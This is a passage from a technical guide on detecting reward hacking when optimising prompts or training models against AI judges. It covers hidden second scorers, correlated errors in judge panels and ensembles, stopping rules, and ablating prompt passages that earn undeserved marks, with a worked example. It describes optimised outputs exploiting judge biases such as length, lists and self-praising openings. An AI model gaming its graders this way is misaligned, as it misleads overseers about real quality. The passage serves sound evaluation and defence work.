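At regular checkpoints, the team runs the starting prompt and the current best prompt on the monitoring items. The scorer that supplies the reward grades the outputs, and so does a second scorer. The team does not use the second scorer's grades or comments to select prompts, and never shows them to the proposer.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this arrangement when training model weights. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. The warning sign is a widening gap between their scores, which a constant bias in either judge can't produce. The study also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. In a prompt search, breaking that share down by criterion would show where the new prompt gains undeserved marks.

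Each checkpoint uses both new items and a new scorer because they reveal different faults. If the first scorer shows a smaller gain on the monitoring items than on the selection items, that suggests luck or memorised detail. If the second scorer shows a smaller gain than the first does on the same outputs, that suggests errors in the first scorer.

The second scorer needs its own check against human graders. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), two held-out scorers from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to the open-ended answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked its hidden judges against human graders in medicine and science. The judges reached F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, about as high as agreement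 between human graders. However, they used the same rubric as the training judge, so they couldn't reveal a fault in the rubric.

At each checkpoint, people should also compare some outputs with those from the starting prompt, without knowing which prompt produced which. If they compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, a series of 48-to-52 losses would look like ties while quality steadily fell. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the win rate is 7 percentage points, so people can detect only large failures this way.

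### Judge panels and reward-model ensembles

The team could average the second scorer into the reward instead of hiding it. If the scorers make different mistakes, an output that one of them overrates will gain less from the average.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared single reward models with averages of five, using summaries of Reddit posts. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds and turned each into several reward models. They then used the reward models to pick the best of many sampled summaries, and used a larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary outputs. Summaries picked using a single reward model won 85.3% of the comparisons. Those picked using an average of five reward models won 87.3% when the five were built on the same pretrained model and 90% when they were built on different pretrained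 models.

Averaging five reward models did not remove the faults that all five shared. After reinforcement learning against the average, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, detected less exploitation than a judge that was not trained on it. A hidden scorer should therefore be a different model trained on different data.

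*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported more encouraging results, but its labels came from a large reward model, not from people. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the difference. As an ensemble grows, the optimised system approaches the one that is best for the scorers' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

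Language-model judges on a panel share many errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula given earlier for overlapping rubric criteria, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs.

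Some of those errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on a preference benchmark with fixed answers, where it scored 92.7% and its best member scored 95.5%. Picking one judge per family didn't help, because judges from different companies shared nearly as many errors as judges from the same company. The team also needs labelled items to find out which judge is best.

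Afrin and Shihab tested the effect on selection directly. Five scorers picked the best of 32 answers from a small model to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging five scores overstated the winner's quality much less than using a single scorer did, but it raised the share of correct picks by only 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average of all five picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for a perfect selector. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was detectably better than the plain average.

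In the legal exam study, the prompt that Elganayni and colleagues optimised against a group of judges scored lower with the strict judge. They ran that search only once, so the result is weak evidence against panels in general, but it shows that optimising against a panel doesn't guarantee a prompt that does well with each judge.

Suppose the first judge overrates a new prompt by 9 points, 3 of which come from a bias toward long answers that a second judge shares. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces the error to (9 + 3)/2 = 6 points. Keeping the second judge hidden from the search leaves the reward's error at 9 points, but the gap between the judges reveals 6 of them. Neither arrangement reveals the shared 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is unavoidable without outside evidence, because accurate judges scoring good answers can give the same scores as judges that all overrate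 worse answers. A team with several good judges can average some of them in the reward, but it should keep at least one hidden, because the search adapts to every judge whose scores it uses.

### When to stop

Many optimisers stop when the score stops rising. Wahi's system does so after three rounds without a better pass rate on the training cases. The trouble with this rule follows from the signed gap g, the amount by which the scorer overrates the prompt:

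change in true reward = change in proxy reward − change in g

True reward peaks when the proxy reward and the gap between the two are rising at the same rate. If the gap is still growing at that point, so is the proxy reward, and a rule that stops the search when the proxy reward plateaus will let it continue past the peak. Once the proxy reward levels off, any further growth in the gap is a loss of true reward. A plateau is a safe stopping signal only if the gap has stopped growing, which can't be determined from the proxy reward.

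*Critical-State RL* (2026) gives an invented example in which the proxy reward is 1 − e^(−θ) and exceeds the true reward by 0.15θ, where θ grows as optimisation continues. True reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10, when the proxy reward is 0.847. By step 60, the proxy reward has risen to 0.969 and true reward has fallen to 0.449. Raising the gap's coefficient from 0.08 to 0.45 moves the peak from step 22 to step 2, so a fixed number of rounds isn't a reliable stopping rule either.

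In a simulation of the same example with noisy measurements, a plateau rule stopped at step 19 on average when it followed the proxy reward and at step 9 when it followed the true one. The true rewards were 0.547 and 0.560 respectively, so following the proxy lost little. Noise probably limited the loss by hiding the proxy's slow late rise and ending the search early. With more precise scores, the same rule would run longer and lose more true reward.

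*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward will not fall. The rule treats rewards as vectors and assumes a known limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true one. The search stops as soon as another step would lower any possible true reward within that limit. This can sacrifice real gains, because most of those possible rewards might still be rising. Nobody knows the angle for a language-model judge, so a prompt search needs a measured stopping signal instead.

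A workable rule is to stop the run when the hidden scorer's gain fails to beat its previous best at two successive checkpoints, or when the budget runs out. Waiting for two checkpoints avoids stopping on one noisy result. Because the rule lets the hidden scorer influence the outcome slightly, the final decision still needs test items and people.

### After the run

The team runs the starting prompt and the chosen prompt on the test items and applies the rule it wrote down. Someone who knows the task then reads the chosen prompt alongside some users' requests.

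Removing one suspect passage at a time and rescoring the prompt on the monitoring items shows what each passage contributes. If the removal lowers only the first scorer's grade, the passage probably exploits that scorer. If it lowers both grades, the passage may be useful, or may exploit an error that both scorers share. If neither grade changes, the passage can be deleted. For long prompts, Biddulph and Carroll had a language model divide the text into segments and repeatedly propose sets of segments to drop, showing it the results of its earlier proposals.

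Rescoring is necessary even when an edit looks harmless, because instructions interact. Four of Wahi's cases timed out because the prompt required a file that the model couldn't open. An instruction to skip the file, placed below that requirement, fixed two of them. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed at the top of the section and explicitly given priority.

### A run from start to finish

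Suppose a team is optimising a prompt for advice on difficult decisions at work. A judge grades answers from 0 to 100, and the team has already found that one point from this judge means about the same as one point from the hidden judge. The team has 60 feedback items, 150 selection items, 100 monitoring items and two test sets of 300 items each. It will deploy a new prompt only if people prefer its answers in at least 167 of 300 blind pairs, the smallest majority that is significantly better than chance at the usual 5% level.

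The table shows gains over the starting prompt in points.

| Round | First judge, selection items | First judge, monitoring items | Hidden judge, monitoring items | People preferring the new answer, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| 9 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 26 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 25 |

The search stops at round 12 because the hidden judge's gain has twice failed to exceed its previous best of 5 points. The optimised score is still rising, so a rule that stops the search when that score plateaus would have let it continue. On the first test set, the gain is 10 points on the first judge's scores and 4 on the hidden judge's. People prefer the new answer in 153 pairs and the old one in 147 (51% to 49%).

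Of the 12 points, about 2 came from luck or overfitting to the selection items, and about 6 came from errors that the hidden judge doesn't share. The other 4 could come from better advice or from errors that both judges share. The human result has a 95% interval of 45% to 57%, so it's compatible with a small improvement or a small decline. Distinguishing a 51% preference from an even split would take at least 9,600 pairs.

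The team rejects the prompt. People found it no worse, but it is longer, nobody has shown a benefit, and the interval does not rule out harm. The raters may have missed an improvement that the hidden judge detected, such as fewer mistakes about employment law. A lawyer could check the pairs where the hidden judge and the raters disagreed most. If the new answers did contain fewer mistakes, the team would need to change its measure and run a new test rather than reinterpret this one.

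The team reads the prompt and finds three additions. One makes the model consider who else the decision affects, another makes it begin every answer by declaring that it has weighed all perspectives, and the third adds a closing summary. The team removes each in turn and rescores the prompt on the monitoring items.

| Passage removed | Gain, first judge | Gain, hidden judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
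| Opening declaration | 6 | 4 |
| Closing summary | 7 | 3 |
| Who else is affected | 8 | 1 |
| Opening declaration and closing summary | 3 | 3 |

The declaration earns 4 points from the first judge and none from the hidden one, and most of the summary's gain also appears only with the first judge. The team deletes both and keeps the instruction about other people. Because this is a new prompt, the team tests it on the unused second test set. People now prefer the new answer in 171 of 300 pairs, or 57%, with an interval of 51% to 63%.

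That meets the rule, so the team accepts the edited prompt. Because this was the second chance to pass, the risk of accepting a prompt that is no better has risen from about 2.5% to at most 5%. On the same monitoring items, the accepted prompt gains 3 points on the judge that guided the search, compared with 10 for the rejected prompt.
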